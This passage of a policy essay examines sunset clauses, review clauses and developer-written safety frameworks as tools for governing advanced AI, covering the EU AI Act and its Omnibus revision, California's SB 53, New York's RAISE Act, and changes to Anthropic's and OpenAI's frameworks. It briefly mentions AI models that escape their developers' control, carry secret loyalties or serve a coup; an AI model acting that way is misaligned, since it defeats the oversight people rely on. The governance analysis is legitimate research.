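However, the surveillance continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they run out, and the intelligence court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. The power will therefore last about nine months past its expiry, until 17 March 2027. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that nobody had tested this arrangement in court, though the Congressional Research Service notes that in 2008 the intelligence court enforced directives under a similar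 clause in an earlier law. Some allowance for unfinished work is reasonable, but a government that expects a lapse can obtain a new order just before the deadline. Drafters could limit this by ending all existing orders within, say, sixty days of expiry.

Section 702 also contained restraints, including limits on how agencies search the data they collect. These lapse along with the power once the last orders expire. The government should then need an individual court order, based on probable cause, for most of the targets it now covers in bulk. But a few days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. If a president did so and the courts allowed it, the lapse would have led to surveillance with fewer statutory limits. It is safer to draft laws so that the power expires but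 the prohibitions are permanent.

The check may not last long. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Himes and his Senate counterpart Mark Warner wanted a renewal before the new Congress arrives. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. A common way round a sunset clause is to attach the renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass, so a good clause would require a separate vote.

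### Texas agency reviews

Texas has set expiry dates for its state agencies since 1977. Most agencies close after a fixed period, usually twelve years, unless the legislature passes a law to continue them. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public examines each agency beforehand and recommends whether to keep, change or abolish it. By the early 2020s the legislature had abolished roughly forty agencies and merged about fifty more into others. Most agencies survive with changes. Permanent staff spend months collecting evidence before each vote, so legislators have much better evidence than Congress usually gets.

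In 2017, however, the legislature failed to pass the bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, even though nobody wanted to abolish it. Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, had used the bill as leverage to press the house to pass measures on property taxes and on transgender people's use of bathrooms. The governor had to call a special session to rescue the board. A deadline gives bargaining power to anyone who minds a lapse less than others do. If an agency regulating advanced AI faced such a deadline, the developers it regulated would have that power.

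Expectations for sunset clauses in general should be modest. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* associates their adoption by American states with a 27% rise in income per person within ten years. That is far too large to be the effect of expiry dates, and other differences between adopting and non-adopting states probably explain most of it. According to the study, sunset laws need credible design and enforcement to help.

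### Intelsat and interim treaties

Treaties can expire too, or at least commit their members to replace them. One example is Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his AGI project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964, two years after Congress authorised the project. These gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, ran the system. In return, the United States promised to negotiate permanent arrangements later and to let every member help shape them.

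Intelsat's interim agreements required its governing committee to report on options for replacing them and the United States to call a conference, which it did in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that broke a deadlock, and the members settled the text in May 1971. The new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

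This is a success for the procedural approach. A dominant power accepted temporary rules, used its advantage while they lasted, and then gave up much of its control on schedule. But the conditions were favourable. According to Forethought, everybody expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was trading away a position it would lose anyway, and the Europeans knew they would have more bargaining power later.

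MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project copies the structure. Members must make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived.

With AGI, the balance of power may shift the other way. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill himself expects that an intelligence explosion could soon turn a small lead into a decisive advantage. Five years after AGI, the United States might have far more power over its partners than it had when it signed, and little reason to give any up. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to make the Intelsat trade if it expects its dominance to grow.

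The trigger makes this worse because the draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A system could be decisive in weapons research or hacking well before it could do plumbing more cheaply than people, so the countdown might start late. Whoever appointed the expert committee would also have some control over when the countdown started.

The clause on definitive arrangements also sets no penalty for missing the deadline. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 handled this better. The elected assembly had two years to adopt a permanent constitution by a two-thirds vote. If it fell short, the text could go to a referendum, and if that failed too, voters would elect a new assembly. The assembly finished in May 1996, just in time. An AGI treaty could make the United States the party that needs a new agreement by providing that, if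 the members miss the deadline, the American vote falls to 40% and every decision needs the consent of six of the nine founders.

### Short pauses and lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, proposes much shorter terms. Viatopia is his word for a society on track for a near-best future. As AI progress accelerates, the leading country might pause frontier development for a month, then decide it needs another month, and then several more. A one-month pause is far easier to agree on than one lasting decades, and one country could do it alone without losing its lead. Each extension would also draw on better information and better AI advice than people have today.

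He suggests something similar for a constitution. Once aligned human-level AI exists, the leading country would invite representatives of every country to a month-long convention on how to govern the world that follows. If they weren't ready, they could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it.

The same essay describes how this can go wrong. Leaders of a world government might be able to secure their power for only ten years, but they could use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity", because a series of temporary extensions keeps them in power indefinitely.

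The process is so dangerous because the terms get longer. Suppose that the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each renewal. If every term lasts ten years, they need 63 terms to rule for 630 years, and their chance of getting through all of them is about 0.1%. If the first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, they need only six terms, and the chance is 53%. A renewable power should therefore have terms of fixed length, and its holder should have no say in changing them. A cap on total time in power would be safer still.

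Jacob Watts, replying to MacAskill on the forum, objected that the convention example illustrates the same danger. A constitution that lasts a month, then a year, then longer describes a world sliding into lock-in, and need not involve more deliberation. He also saw a difference between the two cases. Leaders who want power want it throughout, while people who pause to think may change their minds, so it is less clear why their terms should keep growing.

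Watts is right about the constitution. Even a one-year constitution would have to put someone in command of the police and the AI systems, and those people would be in charge when it was renegotiated. If no government would exist after it expired, almost everyone would prefer to renew it. The fixed terms would help, and so would barring anyone who holds office under a temporary constitution from helping to draft its successor.

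The pause has the opposite problem. It expires unless the country it restrains renews it, so a leader who wants to race ahead can let it lapse. That makes it a poor check on power but an easy way to gain time for a leader who already wants it. OscarD, another forum commenter, added that people who oppose any slowdown will see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one, and that advertising the possibility of extensions may make it harder to build a coalition, though he didn't want to hide that possibility. An upper limit on the total length would address part of the worry, but it would also end the pause even if people still needed more time.

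### Sunsets in AI bills and laws

Several recent AI measures contain an expiry date, and the things that expire are very different:

| Measure | What expires | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on enforcing state AI laws, in the budget bill that the US House passed in May 2025 | A restraint on the states, after ten years | States can regulate AI again |
| SANDBOX Act, a US Senate bill of September 2025 | Waivers that free AI companies from federal rules, after two years | The company must follow the rules again |
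| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of September 2025 | A compulsory federal testing programme for advanced AI, after seven years | Developers no longer have to take part |
| Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024, which legislators extended in 2025 | A state AI office and a scheme for testing products under relaxed rules, in July 2027 | The office and the scheme end |
| EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | The Commission's power to amend parts of the law, after five years | The power continues for another five |

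The Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The ban's ten-year limit was hardly a concession, because both supporters and opponents expected the important decisions about AI to be made within those ten years.

The two Senate bills use sunset clauses in opposite ways. Under the SANDBOX Act, exemptions expire and the rules remain, which is the right arrangement for a safeguard. But companies could renew their waivers for up to ten years in total, so the Act's effect would depend on how readily officials agreed to renewals. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the safeguard itself expires. Its sponsors may have needed that to attract support, as Dziuda and Loeper's model would suggest, but in seven years the largest developers could end the safeguard just by preventing a vote. Letting the testing duty continue while the government's power to add new requirements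 expired would have kept much of the flexibility without that risk.

Unlike a typical sunset clause, the EU's renews by default. The Commission's power to update the Act renews every five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. Either can end the power alone, which makes the check stronger than it looks, but one of them still has to notice and object in time.

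## Review clauses and delegated updating

Unlike a sunset clause, a review clause leaves the rule in force whatever happens, so powerful people cannot end a safeguard by blocking a vote to renew it. The drawback is that usually nobody faces consequences if the review is late or ignored. Delegated updating lets a regulator change the details itself after a review, without waiting for the legislature.

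### The adaptive loop

Adaptive regulation combines the two devices in a loop. Regulators observe a rule's effects, revise it through a procedure set in advance when a signal shows that it needs changing, and record what they learned for next time. The loop fails if any step is missing. For example, a regulator with excellent data but no power to change the rule cannot act on what it finds.

Statutes are hard to change, so legislators have to build such a loop deliberately. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recommends making learning a continuous part of regulation, including learning how well regulators learn.

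The EU has tried this more than once. Between 2022 and 2024 it adopted eight major laws on the digital economy, covering AI, online platforms, data sharing, computer chips, product cybersecurity and the computer systems of financial firms. A comparison of the eight on 14 features of adaptive regulation, from data collection to impact assessments, shows plenty of review dates and few signals that could prompt a review sooner:

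| Step | What the laws provide | What most of them lack |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Most oblige regulators to collect data on at least some effects | Live data, which only the Digital Services Act comes close to providing |
| Detect | Nearly all set review dates, typically every three to five years | Indicators for judging whether the law works, which only the AI Act and the Chips Act define |
| Revise | The Commission can update many details itself | A way for a member state or an agency to start a revision |
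| Learn | The AI Act creates a board of national representatives that can recommend amendments | Any body with that job |

The most serious gap is that only the Commission can start revisions. Parliament and the Council can ask it to propose a new law, but it may refuse if it gives reasons, so it can block corrections that both want. One remedy would be to let governments representing, say, 35% of the EU's population demand a review. The Commission would have to examine the problem and answer in public, but nobody would gain a new veto.

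Even if the Commission is willing to update the AI Act's rules, it needs evidence to do so. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) traces how that evidence is supposed to reach it. Companies test their systems, national authorities and EU advisory bodies collect the results, and the Commission decides whether to adapt the rules. The paper finds no clear technical basis for passing the results to the Commission, and recommends standard testing environments that would produce comparable data. Companies may also hesitate to join the Act's regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out products under official supervision, because they fear penalties under other laws, such as medical device law.

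### What the Commission can change in the AI Act

The AI Act divides its contents between parts that the Commission can amend and parts that need a new law:

| Part of the Act | When the Commission must review it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the high-risk list, within its eight existing areas | Every year | The Commission |
| The eight areas, such as education and policing | Every four years, first by August 2028 | Parliament and Council |
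| The list of banned practices | Every year | Parliament and Council |
| The computing threshold for general-purpose models | Whenever necessary | The Commission |
| Basic definitions, such as "AI system" | In the general review every four years, first by August 2029 | Parliament and Council |

The Commission can therefore correct numbers and examples quickly, but not concepts. If a dangerous use of AI appeared in a field outside the eight areas, the Commission could only propose a law.

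When the Commission uses its own power, it adopts a "delegated act". Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months. If neither objects, the act takes effect. Either can revoke the Commission's power at any time, but acts already in force remain valid.

Objecting to a delegated act is hard because the Council needs a qualified majority and Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those who are absent. In 2022, some members of Parliament tried to block a delegated act that classed certain gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments. They lost by 278 votes to 328, but they needed 353 votes, so even a 300 to 290 win would not have blocked the act.

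This default makes correction easy, but it is a weak defence against loosening. The Act guards against loosening mainly through a legal test. The Commission may take a use off the high-risk list only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The EU's Court of Justice can annul an act that fails this test, but judges are reluctant to second-guess technical assessments. Drafters could copy the directional vetoes described earlier, so that a delegated act that tightens a safeguard takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, while one that loosens it needs the approval of both.

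### Updating the computing threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

In 2025, researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would cross such thresholds. They expected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶, with each year adding more than the last. If the Commission wants the strict duties to apply to only a few developers, it will have to act. But raising the threshold tenfold would remove only a little more than half of the models, and the number above it would keep growing.

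Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that adjusts automatically. In their median forecast, a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far covers a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Because the threshold follows the largest run, no official has to update it and nobody can lobby over the number.

This moving threshold can exempt models that are still dangerous, despite its appeal. Suppose the largest training run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold, one-tenth of that, is 5 × 10²⁵. If one company then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶. This exempts new models just below that level without making them any safer, even if they can help someone make a biological weapon.

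Which threshold is better depends on the purpose of the rule. A fixed threshold, revised based on tests, makes more sense for misuse by outsiders, because that risk depends on what a model can do. Concentration of power depends on who is far ahead of everyone else, which a moving threshold tracks better. A single number probably cannot serve both purposes, and reviewers who consider only whether 10²⁵ is still the right figure would overlook this.

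The Act allows exceptions to the threshold. A developer above it can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one. Officials can then correct individual mistakes without changing the threshold for everyone, but handling these cases takes staff time, which becomes a serious constraint if hundreds of developers apply.

### The Digital Omnibus

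The first big revision of the Act did not come from a scheduled four-year review or a delegated act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, which Parliament and the Council adopted the following summer as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to start. Its main changes point in different directions:

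| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Duties for uses on the high-risk list start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 | Looser for 16 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 | Looser for 12 months |
| Companies must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level | Looser |
| A narrower definition of "safety component" makes fewer product features high-risk | Looser |
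| From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, including general systems without reasonable safeguards | Stricter |
| The Commission's AI Office gets more detailed powers to inspect and fine companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models | Probably stricter |

This can be read as error correction. According to the preamble, the technical standards companies need for compliance were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. Starting on time would have raised costs without a matching gain in safety. The new bans also look like a review clause working as intended. The preamble refers to the duty to keep the list of banned practices under review, and "nudification" apps spread after the original law was written. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act*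 (2026), presents the whole package as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions.

The other reading is that the EU loosened the rules because companies and governments worried about competitiveness. Industry had publicly asked for a postponement, and late standards explain the new dates but not the weaker duty to train staff or the narrower definition. The 16-month delay also exempts more systems, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Some of these systems may stay in use for many years, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

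Critics of the Act were not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they gained time without fixing the law. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by public policy professor Philip Haynes, describes the Omnibus as the result of a growing political debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

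Both readings are partly right. It was sensible to postpone duties that companies had no agreed way to meet, and the bans filled a gap. But most of the high-risk duties had never applied, so nobody had evidence of how they worked in practice, and the EU revised them without completing the first step of the loop. It had learned only that its own preparations were late, which is a poor reason to think a rule mistaken. Accepting that reason also gives anyone who dislikes a rule and helps prepare for it an incentive to work slowly.

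The Omnibus is evidence against the worry that fixed rules are slow to amend. It took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the original Act. But the August deadline helped by putting pressure on everyone, and so did large companies' support for the main change. A correction that those companies opposed would probably take longer.

### Do scheduled reviews happen?

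The Act's four-year reviews are not yet due, so evidence on whether such reviews happen must come from older laws. The best-known American example is the Clean Air Act. Since 1977 it has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national limits on common air pollutants, and revise them where appropriate, by the end of 1980 and every five years after that.

The EPA has often been late in reviewing its air pollution limits. It set its limit for lead in 1978, studied newer evidence in the 1980s, and decided not to propose a change. It did not revise the limit until 2008, when it cut it by 90% after an environmental group sued over the missed reviews and a court set a deadline. The EPA revised its limit on particles in 1987, and the next review was due in 1992. The American Lung Association sued, and the agency finished the review in 1997 under a court order, setting the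 first limits on the finest particles.

The EPA did not complete a review every five years as the clause required, but the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue the agency for missing a deadline. That right was still valuable, and without it the lead limit might have lasted even longer. The Act also requires the EPA to consult independent scientists and to explain any important departure from their advice.

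European review clauses usually lack this kind of enforcement. The EU's 1996 directive on databases created a new property right for companies that invest in compiling them. The Commission had to report on it by about the start of 2001 and every three years after that, but the first evaluation appeared in December 2005 and the second in 2018. The 2005 evaluation found no proof that the right had increased database production and listed abolition among the options, but the EU kept the right.

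This is a clear case of the frozen-rules objection, even though the rule was not entrenched and the law had a review clause. The Commission reviewed the rule late and found little evidence for it, but left it alone because some publishers valued the right and no one was obliged to act. Other EU reviews have been more punctual. The Commission's first two reports on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, were one and two months late. In 2018 the European Court of Auditors criticised review clauses because they often didn't make clear what the Commission had to deliver.

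A better clause would name the reviewer, the questions and the data, and would let outsiders go to court if the review did not appear. It would also require the regulator to respond to the findings by proposing a change or giving reasons for keeping the rule. For a safeguard, the penalty for a missed review should fall on whoever caused the delay. For example, if the developers failed to provide the data, their permitted training compute could stay frozen until they did.

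### Automatic triggers

Fixed dates are a crude way to schedule reviews of AI rules because the technology changes at an uneven pace. A trigger instead starts a review, or changes a rule, when a measured event occurs. For example, regulators might have to re-examine a safety rule after a set number of serious incidents, or when small firms' compliance costs exceed a set share of their revenue.

An event can trigger either a review of a rule or a change to it. If it only triggers a review, someone still has to decide what to do, and a powerful actor can lobby them. If it changes the rule directly, lobbyists lose that chance, but the drafters have to guess the right response years in advance. A proposal in JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, takes the second approach. Legislators would pass laws now that work like a decision tree, with different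 regulations starting automatically depending on AI's effects.

Automatic updating can go wrong, as it did with Social Security in the United States. In 1972 Congress passed a law to raise benefits automatically with inflation, so that it would not have to vote on each increase. The formula counted inflation twice for people who had not yet retired. In the high inflation of the 1970s, their promised benefits grew far faster than Congress had intended, and in 1977 it had to pass another law to fix the formula. An automatic updating formula is still a substantive rule, so entrenching one is open to the full objection against frozen rules.

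In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose an automatability trigger, under which some duties would start only once AI can do the necessary compliance work cheaply. They disagree about how much AI regulation is desirable, but both expect AI systems to take over much of this work, such as testing models, watching for incidents and filing reports.

Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and that makes an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halves the cost. Today human experts do much of the work of testing for this, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed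 that:

- could tell whether the law covered a model, with no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives;
- was available to every affected company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model;
- produced a summary that people could easily understand and check.

The figures are only illustrations, and a 1% error rate is less reassuring than it looks. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, a test that meets this standard will flag about as many harmless models as dangerous ones. These false alarms are tolerable if people check the flagged models. Missed dangerous models matter more, since a single one could cause a disaster.

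O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the main risk, which is that dangerous abilities may arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap, so the law would start too late. They also note that AI cannot automate away every compliance burden. Guarding a data centre takes physical work, and a required six-month wait before releasing a model lasts six months however good the software is. An advantage of the proposal is that it would create a market for compliance tools, since companies would know that a law depended on those tools.

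The proposal is better at allowing correction than at binding officials and developers. It addresses the complaint that early rules cost too much, but a Commerce Secretary who opposed the law could decide that no test was good enough, and developers who opposed it could avoid building one. The capability gap might grow the longer they waited. Automatability triggers therefore suit duties that people oppose mainly because of cost. They are a bad fit for checks on a possible seizure of power, such as inspecting models for secret loyalties, because those checks have to start while other people can still enforce them.

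A backstop date would remove much of the danger, because the duty would begin when the trigger was met or on the backstop date, whichever came first. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus worked this way. High-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept the final dates. Companies can now plan around fixed dates, and the Commission has no say over when the duties start, but the duties will not start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

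### Adapting rules without making them arbitrary

A rule that officials can change quickly is hard to rely on. Companies may not know what to build, and an official who can rewrite a rule at will can use it against opponents. In EU law this is a problem of legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know their exact obligations.

The best reply is that a predictable process can provide much of the legal certainty companies need, even when the rules change. If companies know when reviews will take place, what evidence could lead to a change and who will decide, they can prepare. The law can keep its basic definitions and rights stable while technical details change faster, and regulators can publish the evidence and reasons for each revision.

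A review calendar protects well against arbitrary power but only partly reduces uncertainty. A company planning a three-year project needs to know what the rule will be, and the calendar shows only when it might change. Longer notice periods and temporary exemptions for existing products would help. The Omnibus made such planning harder. Companies that spent money preparing for August 2026 gained less than those that counted on a delay, so some will probably count on another before December 2027. Each postponement makes the next deadline less binding in practice, even when the postponement is justified.

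### When waiting for evidence is too dangerous

The adaptive loop depends on regulators being able to observe harm and then correct the rule. This works for air pollution, which harms people every day, but it doesn't work well for a catastrophe that may happen only once.

Suppose experts think the annual chance of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. Five years without a catastrophe are 95% likely in the first case and 99.5% likely in the second, so after five such years the experts should lower their confidence in the 1% figure only from 50% to 49%. Developers would cite those years in a review, but a reviewer who relaxed the safeguards because of them would be making a serious mistake.

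*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. For extreme risks, it adds that regulators should first specify the outcome they are worried about. They can then explore ways to deal with it, for example by working through scenarios, which helps people imagine the outcome.

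For AI, this would mean that reviewers write down the steps that would lead to a disaster and look for signs of the early ones, rather than counting past disasters. If the feared disaster were a coup, they might check whether one office could instruct military AI systems without anyone else seeing the orders, or whether auditors had lost access to the strongest models. Finding such a sign would be a reason to tighten the rules, but finding none would not be enough by itself to loosen them.

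The same paper warns that companies and others respond to regulation by evading it or stirring up a backlash, and it advises regulators to plan for coping with harm as well as preventing it. That is good advice for anyone trying to bind a powerful actor. A government that relies on a licensing threshold to prevent a seizure of power should also decide in advance what happens if someone trains a model in secret, including who can shut it down and who will warn the public.

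## Laws that fix the duty and let companies write the content

Officials still write the AI Act's rules, even when the Commission updates them often. For the most advanced models, lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have recently preferred a looser approach. They require a developer to write and follow a safety framework, but let the developer decide what it contains and when to change it.

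Letting companies write the content makes correction very easy, since a company that finds a mistake in its framework can fix it the same week. It is much less clear that this approach binds anyone, because each company writes the rules it might want to escape.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

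A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it decides to update the framework. The law sets no thresholds and prescribes no tests, and it does not require the framework to say when the company would stop. But the company must follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. With each new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework.

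The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change. No one else has to approve it. A company could therefore loosen a safeguard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that the old text would have held back, and justify the change the following month. In Barberà and Jackson's terms, changing the rule requires only the company's vote.

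A company that breaks its framework, or fails to publish one, faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the law counts as large, $1 million is less than eighteen hours of revenue. Fines for several violations can add up, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, but the fine alone gives a company in a close race little reason to delay a release.

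SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature would still have to pass any change. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) predicts that the law's scope will evolve as a result, but the required review doesn't include the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which determine which risks and incidents the law covers.

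Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count. A company's leaders could use an obedient model to gather power without meeting this definition, so a framework can comply with the law without mentioning secret loyalties. The law therefore probably offers little protection against a coup.

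### New York and the EU

New York's legislature passed a stronger law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban and brought the Act close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

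New York kept a provision that California lacks, which lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules under the Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office might use that power to fill in some of the content that the statute leaves to companies, but the Act takes effect only in January 2027, and nobody knows how ambitious the office will be.

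In the EU, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the riskiest models a voluntary way to show that they are meeting the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta has to show compliance by other means.

A signatory writes its own framework and decides how much risk it will accept, but the Code sets more of the content than SB 53 does. Every framework must deal with four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company may not go ahead with a model whose risk it judges unacceptable. It must also send its framework and later changes to the Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the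 underlying duties with fines, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations, developers above $500 million revenue | Frontier developers above $500 million revenue | Models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
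| Who can add detail without a new law | Nobody | The new state office | The AI Office, by revising the Code |
| Fines possible from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

The EU's maximum fine is about 3% of a company's annual revenue, which is large enough for the company to take seriously. But the European Commission will find it harder to prove a violation, because the company sets the level of acceptable risk.

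### How Anthropic changed its rules

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, so there is a record of what they do with rules they can rewrite. The oldest framework is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Its first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and attached safeguards to each. PC Gamer quotes its central promise, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's board had to approve any change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the board.

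In October 2024 Anthropic raised the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because it thought the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third level to no longer require protecting a model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

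Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. Anthropic turned some planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, but GovAI stresses that it did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also introduced a public safety roadmap, risk reports and a procedure for outside review. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

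It is hard to say whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or escaping a commitment. Anthropic (2026) presents the change as the result of more than two years of learning what worked. The company had a point that a pause by one developer may hand the lead to a less careful one, but that was just as true in 2023, when it made the promise. The main change was that the models were getting closer to the thresholds, so the promise was more likely to constrain the company. Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted the more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Sailors tie themselves to a mast because they expect to want to get loose, and a commitment that a company can drop when it becomes burdensome doesn't provide that restraint.

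The approval rule made little visible difference, since the board approved each loosening. The board and the Trust both belong to the company, and a trustee who accepted the argument about competitors had no reason to object.

### How OpenAI changed its rules

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk and allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks, saying that it would handle persuasion through other policies. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirmed that the risk had changed and publicly announced the change in requirements. Under both versions the company's leadership made the decisions on the advice of an internal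 safety group, and the board could overrule the leadership.

The 2025 version also required OpenAI to stop developing any model that reached the highest level, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework and adding monitoring that would take about 20% more computing power. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release, which came that week.

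OpenAI can fairly say that the framework worked. It had noticed a dangerous capability and made a substantial sacrifice to guard against it. But to resume, OpenAI had to specify the safeguards, and it also judged whether they were adequate. An outsider can't tell from this whether a two-week halt was long enough or whether a company facing less competition would have waited six months.

### The first accusations under SB 53

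The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation within six weeks of the law's taking effect (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk for cybersecurity, and its framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour by such models. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, a reading it had explained in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy and relied on proxies.

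OpenAI would have had a stronger case if it had formally amended the framework before the release and published a justification, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it reinterpreted the text and so avoided saying that it had changed anything, much as the US Senate's majority did with the rule on ending debate.

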